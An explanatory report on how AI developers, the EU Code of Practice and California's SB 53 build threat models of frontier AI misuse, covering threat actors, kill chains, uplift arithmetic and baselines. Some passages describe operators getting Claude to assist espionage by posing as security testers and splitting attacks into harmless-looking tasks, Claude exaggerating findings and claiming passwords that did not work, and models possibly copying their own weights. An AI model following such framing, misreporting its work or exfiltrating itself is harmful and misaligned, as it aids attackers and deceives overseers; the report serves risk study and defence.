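# Threat models in frontier AI risk: threat actor, misuse mechanism and harm in company frameworks, the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

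## What a threat model is and which documents use one

A threat model describes who could cause harm with something, by what steps, and with what result. Software engineers have written them for computer systems since the 1990s. Since late 2023, companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have written them for their own products, mainly to decide which model abilities require extra safeguards before release. Two legal texts, the EU Code of Practice and the California statute SB 53, now set terms for these threat models.

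A threat model has three parts. The threat actor is the person, group or state that would cause the harm. The misuse mechanism, or pathway, is how the AI model helps that actor through the steps leading to the harm. The harm is the result, and frontier AI documents generally cover only harms above some minimum size.

The owner of a tool-hire shop might worry that a customer will use one of her tools to steal bicycles. The threat actor is an opportunist who cannot pick locks and has little money. The mechanism is a cordless angle grinder, which cuts a steel lock in a minute or two where his bolt cutters fail. The harm is the theft of a bicycle, or of a whole rack of them in one night. If any part is missing, the owner can do little with the rest. Knowing only that grinders cut locks, she has no reason to treat one customer differently from another. She also has no reason to think about grinders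 if she knows only that someone may steal a bicycle.

The AI version has the same structure. A man with a science degree but no laboratory experience wants to poison a large number of people. He finds written instructions, but his attempts fail and he can't work out why. A chatbot diagnoses his mistakes over several weeks, which keeps him going when he would otherwise have given up, and many people die. Experts could dispute any part of this. The man might give up anyway, he might lack practical skills that advice can't supply, or he might manage one poisoning but not a hundred. If he were a trained chemist, the same chatbot might contribute nothing to the same harm.

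The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice among the industry association's member companies, describes two ways to start a threat model. Analysts may start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and work back to what a model could contribute, or start from something a model can do and work forward to the harm it might cause. The Forum says good practice usually combines the two. Analysts draw on expert surveys, tabletop exercises, forecasts and the history of comparable technologies. The finished scenario should specify the tasks the attacker faces, the model abilities he would exploit and the other tools he would need. The Forum concedes that developers have limited evidence about these pathways to harm because they lack the historical precedents of older industries, and a detailed scenario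 can look better founded than it is.

### The origin in security engineering

The Forum traces threat modelling to cybersecurity and national security. Three methods from computer security show what AI developers adopted and what they had to change.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees in a 1999 article. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top, the ways of reaching it underneath, and the ways of doing each of those below that, down to steps small enough to judge. The analyst can then work out the cost of the goal by putting a cost on every bottom step, adding up the steps that the attacker must all complete and taking the cheapest of any alternatives. Help with a step therefore matters only if it makes the goal cheaper to reach. Suppose the bicycle thief could learn to pick the lock for £200 or buy a grinder for £90, so that the theft costs him £90. If a shop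 hires out grinders at £20, the cost falls to £20. If the shop instead teaches lock-picking for £100, the theft still costs £90, because buying a grinder is still cheaper.

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in the same year, starts from the system, so an analyst can complete it without deciding who the attackers are. The analyst diagrams how data moves through the software and checks each element for six kinds of attack, whose initials make up the name: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

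AI threat models most closely resemble the risk assessments described in SP 800-30, a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology revised in 2012. These assessments cover actor, mechanism and harm under other names. The assessor records the threat sources and, for hostile ones, rates their capability, their intent and how closely they target the organisation. The assessor then records the events those sources could set off, the vulnerabilities and surrounding conditions that would let an event succeed, its likelihood, and its impact.

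These methods are for analysts defending the system they have diagrammed. An AI developer worried about misuse supplies a tool that could be used against a target it neither owns nor can repair, such as a hospital network or a crowded station. STRIDE adapts poorly to this situation because there is no single system to examine element by element. Attack trees adapt best because they already describe the attack from the attacker's side. The threat model's entry for vulnerabilities now also includes the step at which the attacker would fail without help. A system's defender wants to know whether an attacker can break in, while an AI developer wants to know how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the tools he already has, a difference that AI developers call uplift. The developer also has fewer remedies. It can refuse help, restrict who gets it, or give defenders a head start,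 but it cannot secure every target.

Ordinary security threat modelling applies unchanged to theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. In this case, the model is the asset the developer is protecting.

That double role helps explain a difference in vocabulary. Companies mostly use "threat modelling" for the study of misuse, while the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) uses "risk modelling". According to its glossary, people often use the terms interchangeably, but the Code uses "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already "has a specific meaning in cybersecurity". That is a good reason in a document that covers both jobs. One commitment has developers specify the threat actors against whom they protect the model weights, which is threat modelling in the cybersecurity sense. Another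 has them model how a systemic risk might come about. "Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Code calls people who would misuse a model "malicious actors" or "misuse actors".

The Code's risk modelling is a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, which is nearly the same as what the companies call threat modelling. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the Code among other rules, uses both "systemic risk modelling" and "threat modeling" on the same page.

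### Hazard, risk, threshold, safeguard

A threat model describes how someone's actions could lead from a hazard to a harm. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, whether or not anyone plans to use it, such as a grinder's disc or a model's knowledge of toxicology. Samwald and colleagues use a nearly equivalent term, "systemic risk source", and their list of sources ranges from offensive cyber capabilities to the number of people who use the model.

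A risk estimate adds the probability and severity of the harm to a threat model. Under the Code, developers first model the pathways to harm and then estimate the risk, which they may express as simply as "unlikely" with "high" impact. Two assessors could agree on every step of a threat model and still produce risk estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, because they disagree about how many people would attempt it.

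A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or reassess the risk. The threat model gives the reason for setting the threshold at that level. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, quotes Google DeepMind's method in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. A safeguard blocks a step or makes it harder, such as a filter that stops certain answers or an identification check at the hire counter.

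People use "threat model" more loosely than these definitions suggest. METR defines threat models as plausible pathways to catastrophic harm, but its table of the "covered threat models" in each company's policy mostly lists domains such as "Cyber" and "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A domain doesn't specify who the attacker is or what the model does for them, so two companies that both "cover" biological weapons may be guarding against quite different attackers.

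### Misuse, accident and loss of control

In misuse, a person means to do harm and the model helps. In an accident, nobody means to do harm, as when a clinic relies on a model's incorrect dosage advice and patients suffer. In loss of control, harm arises because people can no longer reliably direct, change or stop the model.

Many texts sort risks into only two groups. The Forum separates intentional misuse from inadvertent risks. The legislative findings that open California's SB 53 similarly refer to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and name loss of control among the examples, according to the copy in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Accidents and loss of control should still be treated separately, because people can usually end an accident once they notice it by switching the system off or no longer relying on it, but in a loss of control that remedy fails.

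Loss of control is also hard to fit into the definition of a threat model, because there may be no human threat actor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines threat models broadly enough to avoid this problem, as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which applies that policy, treats "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as a threat model, where misalignment is a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. The threat actor is then the model itself. Anthropic therefore examines whether its models have strong covert capabilities and how much harm to expect from their known misalignment, rather than the skill and intent of a human attacker. It also lists "threat modeling is sufficient" among the claims it has to defend, which is sensible because showing that the listed pathways are safe gives no protection against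 any that were missed.

A single event can fall into more than one category. If someone secretly trains a model to pursue harmful ends, the trainer is misusing it, but to everyone else it looks like loss of control. Anthropic addresses deliberately engineered misalignment in a separate claim. The Code's security provisions also blur the line between the categories. Samwald and colleagues count AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company.

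Frontier AI documents cover misuse more extensively than most safety regimes do. The Forum contrasts them with aviation risk management, which concentrates on unintentional failure. Because of this focus on misuse, the threat actor appears near the start of an AI threat model but has little place in an ordinary product-safety file.

### The documents

Developers publish their thresholds, and some of the threat modelling behind them, in documents that describe how the company assesses and limits severe risks. SB 53 calls these documents frontier AI frameworks. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Such surveys go out of date quickly. METR quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic issued five more versions between February and July 2026, with a different set of thresholds.

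OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, and serves as both its SB 53 framework and its public summary under the EU Code of Practice. When OpenAI (2026) published the second document, it described the first as still the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still assessed its newest model against the existing version, so the April 2025 text remains the one to consult until a replacement appears.

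Google DeepMind added another kind of threshold to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026 and described it in an update to its post on the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025). Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* bases its thresholds on named threat scenarios. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the consultancy Concordia AI.

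CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU Code of Practice as a voluntary tool to help industry comply with the AI Act. The Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code, and Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In a statement among the *AI Act Documents*, the safety chapter's drafters say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the Act's duties on systemic risk. SB 53 is a statute, so it applies without a signature.

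| Document | Version and date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | 2, 15 April 2025; revision under way | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | 28 May 2026 | Company document for compliance with SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Voluntary |
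| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | Current in METR's survey of December 2025 | Voluntary |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | First version, July 2025 | Voluntary |
| EU *Code of Practice*, safety and security chapter | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary code tied to the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Enactment on 29 September 2025 | Statute |

SB 53 makes some company frameworks only partly voluntary. The statute, in AGORA's copy, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false statements about that compliance. Developers still choose their own thresholds, but ignoring a threshold may break the law once it is in a framework published under the statute. This applies to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* but seems not to apply to its *Preparedness Framework* taken by itself. Anthropic handles statutory definitions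 in separate compliance documents, and a footnote in its policy says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain meaning of the words, not as SB 53 defines it, so the phrase can cover different harms in two of the company's documents.

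## Who might misuse a model

Threat actors differ in skill, resources, intent and access, and a change in any of these changes the risk. For example, a man with a grudge against a hospital might want to lock its patient records and demand payment. He can write simple scripts, owns a laptop, has a few hundred pounds to spend and uses the public version of a chatbot.

The most dangerous people are often not the ones who gain most from a model. If the man were a professional penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems, he would be much more likely to succeed, but the chatbot would matter less because he could do most of the work without it.

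Resources include money, time, equipment and colleagues. With ten partners and a year, the man could keep trying after failures and attack forty hospitals. Money can also make up for missing skill, since he could hire a specialist.

Intent covers both whether someone would act and what they want. An extortionist who locks a hospital's records has a reason to restore them once the hospital pays, while an attacker who wants patients to die has none. Developers find intent the hardest property to judge because a poisoner and a toxicology student can ask the same question.

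A threat actor's access includes access to the model and access to the target. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company lets some vetted customers use models without the filters that block weapons-related answers. Someone who obtained such an account would face fewer obstacles than the general public. Someone targeting a hospital might not need to break into its systems if he worked in its IT department.

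### The usual classes

The novice in most AI threat models has some technical training but has never done the work in question. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons referred to people with "basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), wording the company has since changed. An expert acting alone, such as a virologist or a professional hacker, has the skill but must do all the work. A resourced group, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist organisation, can divide the work and buy what it lacks.

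A state programme has salaried specialists, its own laboratories and years to work. The staff who use a model may not know the programme's purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Insiders differ from the other classes because their access matters more than their skill. A technician with keys to a pathogen store or an employee with access to a company's model weights may need little expertise to do damage. All of these classes describe misuse by people and exclude loss of control.

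The low-skill classes contain more people because expertise takes years to acquire. Experts already know much of what a model could explain, so it could help them only a little. Most of a developer's users lack that expertise, and its model could help them much more. However, an expert in growing a virus may know nothing about dispersing it and would be a novice at that step.

### Misusers and weight thieves

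Someone who misuses a released model works through the developer's service, where the developer can filter answers, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without any of those controls, but needs the means to break into the company or bribe its staff, and then the expensive hardware to run a frontier model. Most people who could misuse a chatbot could not do this, but they could get an unfiltered model if a thief posted the weights online.

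It is much easier to steal a customer's API key, the code that lets a program use the model on that customer's account. The thief still has to get past the developer's filters, but the activity appears under the customer's name.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, sorts actors who might steal a model's weights into five categories of "operational capacity". The categories are based on funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure, and each includes the capacities of those below it.

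| Category | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by experienced ones |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
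| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
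| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published work, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations to which the most capable states give highest priority |

RAND rates individual operations, so the same hacker group may belong in OC3 when it spends months on a chosen company and in OC2 when it attacks opportunistically. Insiders share a category with crime syndicates because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment, although an insider usually has far less money and expertise. RAND then pairs each category with a security level. A company at level 3, for example, should be able to stop most OC3 operations. Developers can use such a scale to state which thieves they intend to stop. The EU Code calls this setting a Security Goal.

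The scale measures only the ability to steal a model's weights, so it leaves out intent and the skills needed to misuse the model. A terrorist organisation in OC3 might obtain the weights but have nobody who can work in a laboratory.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the five categories, as defined in 2024, to another kind of theft, that of the techniques and know-how behind better models. A thief still has to train a model with this know-how, but has more ways to obtain it, since an employee can give away an idea in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack methods, six of them specific to this kind of theft. The experts they consulted thought several methods, including the use of exposed passwords and leaks from former employees, were feasible even for OC1 attackers.

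RAND defines an OC3 operation as roughly what ten professionals could do in several months. That comparison with human teams may now need some adjustment, because one person might run such an operation without employing anyone if AI agents do most of the work.

### The actors Anthropic has observed

Anthropic's misuse reports describe people and groups who used its model, Claude, for harmful purposes. Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it sees only activity on its own service. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) covers a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with "only basic coding skills" who sold AI-generated ransomware. The ransomware seller is close to the novice that developers have in mind.

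A month later Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the system, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

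Outsiders can check little of this from the published account. Anthropic did not name the victims, explain why it attributed the group to the Chinese state, or publish technical traces that other security teams could compare with their own records. It inferred the 80 to 90 per cent figure from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. Even if the figure is right, it measures the share of the work Claude did, not uplift, because a state-sponsored team could presumably have done much of that work by hand, more slowly. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

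Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives readers more to check, including technical traces for several cases. Anthropic also says its attribution of one Russian espionage operation is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, an established hacking group. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. It also stole data and delivered malware through hotel WiFi, a technique Microsoft had described in July 2026. Microsoft's description supports Anthropic's account of the method more than its attribution.

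Other cases in Anthropic's report fit the usual classes less neatly. Anthropic identified two operators in a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and one of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in one month. A lone French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, using only stolen API keys. He took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked some thirty AI companies in about four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

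The weapons developers in the report already had expertise and hardware. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude instead of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The cell went back to Claude within hours of an apparently failed test to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic assessed a Russian drone team as freelancers and said it could not verify the team's claims of state funding.

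The five biology cases least resemble the standard threat model. They involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. One researcher, outside the countries Anthropic serves, planned experiments to adapt avian influenza to mammals. He exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the company's filters confined the work to its weakest models. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical. In another case, a customer had the more capable Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour.

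None of these biology cases involves a novice trying to make a weapon, but that doesn't show that such novices are rare. Filters may stop a crude request before it becomes a case worth publishing, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new. Such cases may also miss the most capable actors. Similarly, RAND says that most advanced cyber intruders go undiscovered for years, so records of detected attacks understate what these intruders do.

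For cyber misuse, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader sample in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. GTG-1002 scored 100 and used 30 attack techniques, but dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to the way GTG-1002's operators had Claude chain the techniques together. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

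These figures suggest that security teams can no longer judge how dangerous an attacker is by skill alone. The score measures how concerning Anthropic finds a case and does not predict whether an attack will work, so the figures do not show that novices succeed as often as experts.

### Whether to concentrate on novices

Developers mostly write their thresholds with less-skilled actors in mind. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the association notes that its members' frameworks generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. The reasoning, which applies most directly to biological and chemical weapons, runs roughly as follows:

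1. Far more people have some technical training than have the skill to carry out a mass-casualty attack.
2. A small share of them would like to carry one out, and lack of skill is what stops them.
3. A model could supply the missing skill if they could consult it for long enough.
4. Experts and states already have the skill, so a model adds little to what they can do.
5. Developers can make long consultations about weapons difficult.

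If all five hold, a developer does the most good by denying novices sustained help. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a million people with basic scientific training and a thousand specialists, and that one person in 100,000 in each group would attempt a mass poisoning. On average, ten novices and 0.01 specialists would make an attempt. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 2 per cent, the expected number of successful attacks by novices rises by 0.19. If it raises a specialist's chance from 30 to 40 per cent, the expected number by specialists rises by only 0.001.

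The premise that novices outnumber experts is undisputed, but it is much harder to establish that lack of skill is what stops the few who want to kill. People who give up early leave little evidence, and some may also lack patience or nerve. In 2025 Anthropic itself described the possibility that AI could help individuals build and use such weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

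The same report supports the claim about long consultations, with a reservation. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but concedes that they might instead get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help. It provisionally left that possibility out of its main analysis. If a non-expert does need help over that long, filters can make misuse much harder. In a public test of an earlier version of Anthropic's filters, 339 people got past them on one question about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, and each of those four spent an estimated 33 hours or more.

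The most serious objection is that experts and states are more likely to succeed and could do more harm. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that highly skilled attackers may be capable of the greatest harm, although they may gain less from a model at first and may pay more attention to international norms. The invented numbers also change for a state programme, which already exists and intends to build a weapon, so there is no need to multiply by one in 100,000. If a model raises the programme's chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, the expected number of successes rises by 0.05. That is about a quarter of the increase from novices, but if the state's weapon would do ten times as much damage, the state programme accounts for more of the added harm.

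The claim that experts gain little looks weak for cyberattacks. GTG-1002 and the Russian espionage group already had skilled people, but Claude gave them labour and speed, which can matter as much as knowledge when an attacker has dozens of targets. Less-skilled attackers, such as the hacktivist and the ransomware seller, also gained. A cyber threat model that covers only skilled or only less-skilled attackers therefore omits people whom Anthropic has already caught.

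The case for concentrating on novices is still stronger in biology, because a model can't do the laboratory work and an expert may already have most of the knowledge it offers. That case could weaken as models improve. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models.

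Which safeguards make sense also depends on which actor the developer is trying to stop. Anthropic built its biology filters to keep novices away from information about known weapons, and by design they let through most of the work in two of the five biology cases, on new venoms and toxins. The same research could lead to painkillers or to poisons, and the filters could not detect which the scientists intended to make. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Those programmes rely on checking who the customer is, and a state laboratory with a genuine record of medical research might pass the check.

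## How a model could help: pathways, bottlenecks and uplift

Most attacks take a sequence of steps, which security analysts call a kill chain, and an attacker who fails at an essential step fails altogether. A model's help usually matters most at the bottleneck, the step that stops the most attackers. For example, a chatbot that writes ransom notes is little help to an attacker who cannot get into a hospital's network.

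### Building the chain

In its February 2026 report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum recommends starting with a disaster scenario, perhaps one modelled on NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. The scenario should then specify the vulnerabilities the attacker exploits, the techniques used, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact.

Developers often borrow a published scheme for the stages of an attack. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, describes how an attack progresses. MITRE ATT&CK is more detailed. It lists 14 tactics, which are objectives such as getting into a network or moving between machines inside it, and the techniques attackers use for each.

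The Forum asks developers to state their assumptions, including the tools, skills and resources the attack requires, the attacker's capability and goals, and the vulnerabilities the threat model covers. These assumptions can change the result. For example, if an analyst assumes that the attacker already has a working password, the analysis leaves out a step at which many novices fail and any help a model could give them there.

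Attackers can reorder, repeat or skip the tactics listed in ATT&CK. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, therefore selected tactics separately for each of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They kept a tactic as a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. They decided against attack trees because a tree drawn for one network would not represent others, and a larger tree would have more branches than experts could realistically estimate.

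Once the chain is complete, developers can test the model at the steps where attackers most often fail. The Frontier Model Forum calls these tests bottleneck assessments. They measure whether a model performs a task significantly better than the other resources an attacker could use. For cyberattacks, the tasks include planning, finding zero-days and writing complex malware. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) has a similar list for biology, from generating ideas and acquiring materials to releasing a weapon.

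### Kinds of help

A model could help the man with a grudge against a hospital in several ways. It could give him information, such as how hospitals usually store their records. It could troubleshoot, working out why his program crashed. It could also plan the attack, write and run the program for him, or repeat the whole operation against forty hospitals.

Information is the easiest of these to find elsewhere, and it may not help with the hardest part of the task. The Forum warns that information alone may not be enough to make a biological weapon, because the attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

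Troubleshooting is harder to replace because the answer depends on what the person did wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes diagnosing a failed virology experiment, and fixing the next one, as an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. A search engine cannot suggest a cause from a photograph of the failed experiment.

A model's plan can change which steps the attacker has to take. If the model also carries out those steps, the attacker's skill and available time matter less. A person can supervise only a limited number of attacks at once, but the Forum points out that a fully autonomous system could operate continuously against many targets.

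Murray and colleagues group the effects by what changes for the attacker. "Efficacy uplift" is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, "volume uplift" is a larger number of attacks, and "target uplift" is the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims. Troubleshooting mainly improves efficacy, while automation can increase all three.

The Forum leaves open how to compare help spread across many people with help concentrated in one. A thousand novices who each become slightly more capable might overwhelm defenders even though none could carry out a large attack alone. Testing one user at a time would not detect that danger.

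### A four-step calculation

Suppose an attack on a hospital has four steps. The attacker must get into the network, reach the records system, lock the records before staff notice, and prevent the hospital from restoring them. In this invented example, the chances of success at each step are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.005, so 0.5 per cent of attempts succeed. If twenty attackers each make ten attempts a year, one attempt a year succeeds on average.

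A model that raises the chance of success at the third step from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the overall success rate to 1.5 per cent and the expected number of successes to three a year. If the model instead raises the chance at the first step from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall success rate becomes 0.9 per cent and the expected number is 1.8 a year.

The improvement at the first step is larger in percentage points, 40 against 20 at the third, but it raises the attackers' chance of success by less. The steps' probabilities are multiplied together, so only the ratio matters. The third step's probability triples, from 0.1 to 0.3, while the first step's rises 1.8 times, from 0.5 to 0.9. Even a model that guaranteed entry to the network could only double the attackers' chance of success. By the same arithmetic, a filter that brought the third step back down to 0.1 would prevent two of the three expected attacks.

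A model can also increase the number of attempts without changing each attempt's chance of success. If each attacker could make thirty attempts a year, we would expect three successes from 600 attempts. With the improvement at the third step as well, we would expect nine. Developers who test only whether the model makes an attacker more skilful would find a threefold increase but miss the effect of the extra attempts.

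Murray and colleagues use the same structure on a larger scale. They multiply the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from each success to estimate an expected annual loss in dollars. They enter ranges rather than single numbers and combine them by repeated random sampling. In seven of their nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated loss above a baseline without significant AI use. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the gains did not consistently favour low-skilled or highly skilled attackers.

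The estimates are weak. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. To produce estimates on a larger scale, Murray and colleagues used language models as simulated experts, which often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attempts than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing them still helps experts who disagree about the total find the specific number they disagree on.

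### Whether the steps are independent

The multiplication is correct if each number is the chance of completing that step for attackers who have already completed the earlier ones. Analysts rarely have such numbers. If they use the average chance for all attackers instead, they assume that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, but someone who is good at one step is often good at the others.

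Multiplying the average success rates for each step of an attack assumes that the steps are independent, which can understate the original risk and greatly overstate the uplift from a model. Suppose an attack requires two steps. One attacker in ten is skilled and succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each step, while the rest succeed 10 per cent of the time. The average at each step is 18 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives an overall success rate of about 3 per cent. The correct rate is 9 per cent, almost all of it due to the skilled attackers. If a model raises everyone else to 90 per cent at the first step, the correct rate rises to about 16 per cent, which is less than double, but multiplying the averages gives a fivefold rise.

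An assessor can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker would probably consult the same model at every step. If the model improved each chance in the hospital example by only 30 per cent, the expected number of attacks would rise from one to almost 2.9. That is nearly as many as if it tripled the chance at the bottleneck, but an assessor who tested the steps separately might dismiss each improvement as minor.

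Retries cause a further problem. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance at some step has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if failing has no consequences for him and each try is independent. Helping him keep trying might then matter more than improving his skill. Murray and colleagues note that tries may not be independent, since an attacker who has found a way to move through a network can use it again. They ask experts for a single probability for each tactic that covers every time the attacker uses it, and they describe their rule that every step must succeed as a "first-order approximation".

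The hospital can also use a model to find its own weaknesses, which might lower attackers' chance of success at the first step even as they improve at the third. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding a bottleneck than for forecasting how many hospitals will suffer an attack.

### Choosing the baseline

In the hospital example, the model that helps at the third step produces an uplift of two attacks a year over what attackers could achieve without it. This triples the number of attacks, but a multiple doesn't show the size of an increase unless the baseline is also given. Tripling a risk of one attack in a thousand years would add only two attacks in a thousand years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends expressing increases in risk in absolute terms.

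"Without the model" can mean several things. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that uplift studies typically compare a model with internet searches. This comparison suits a novice who would otherwise use a search engine, but search engines now provide AI-generated answers, which researchers have to block so that the search-only group gets no help from AI.

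Some developers instead compare a model with the resources available in a fixed year, such as 2023. The Frontier Model Forum says this avoids a "shifting goalpost". If the baseline is updated as ordinary resources improve, a new model can look no more helpful than its predecessor even though an attacker using it could do much more. The Forum also thinks a fixed year may become too inflexible. An attacker in 2030 will not be using the internet of 2023, and evidence about what people could do with 2023 resources will become harder to collect.

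Other available models are a third possible baseline. If an attacker can already get the same help from another company's chatbot, withholding a new model may prevent very little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download. A release that only reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk. Most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically. SB 53 contains a narrower version of this idea, an exclusion for publicly accessible information.

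This baseline becomes a problem when several models come out one after another. In the invented figures below, attackers are somewhat more successful with each model than with the one before it.

| Best model available | Expected attacks a year | Increase over the previous row | Increase over a world without AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | – |
| Model A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
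| Model C | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Model D | 3.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Each model looks safer than the last when measured against its predecessor, even though the expected number of attacks has almost quadrupled. Suppose every developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that adds more than 1.5 attacks a year. The promise applies from Model B onwards if the baseline is no AI models, but it never applies if the baseline is the best existing model.

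*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' policies do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* rejects justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

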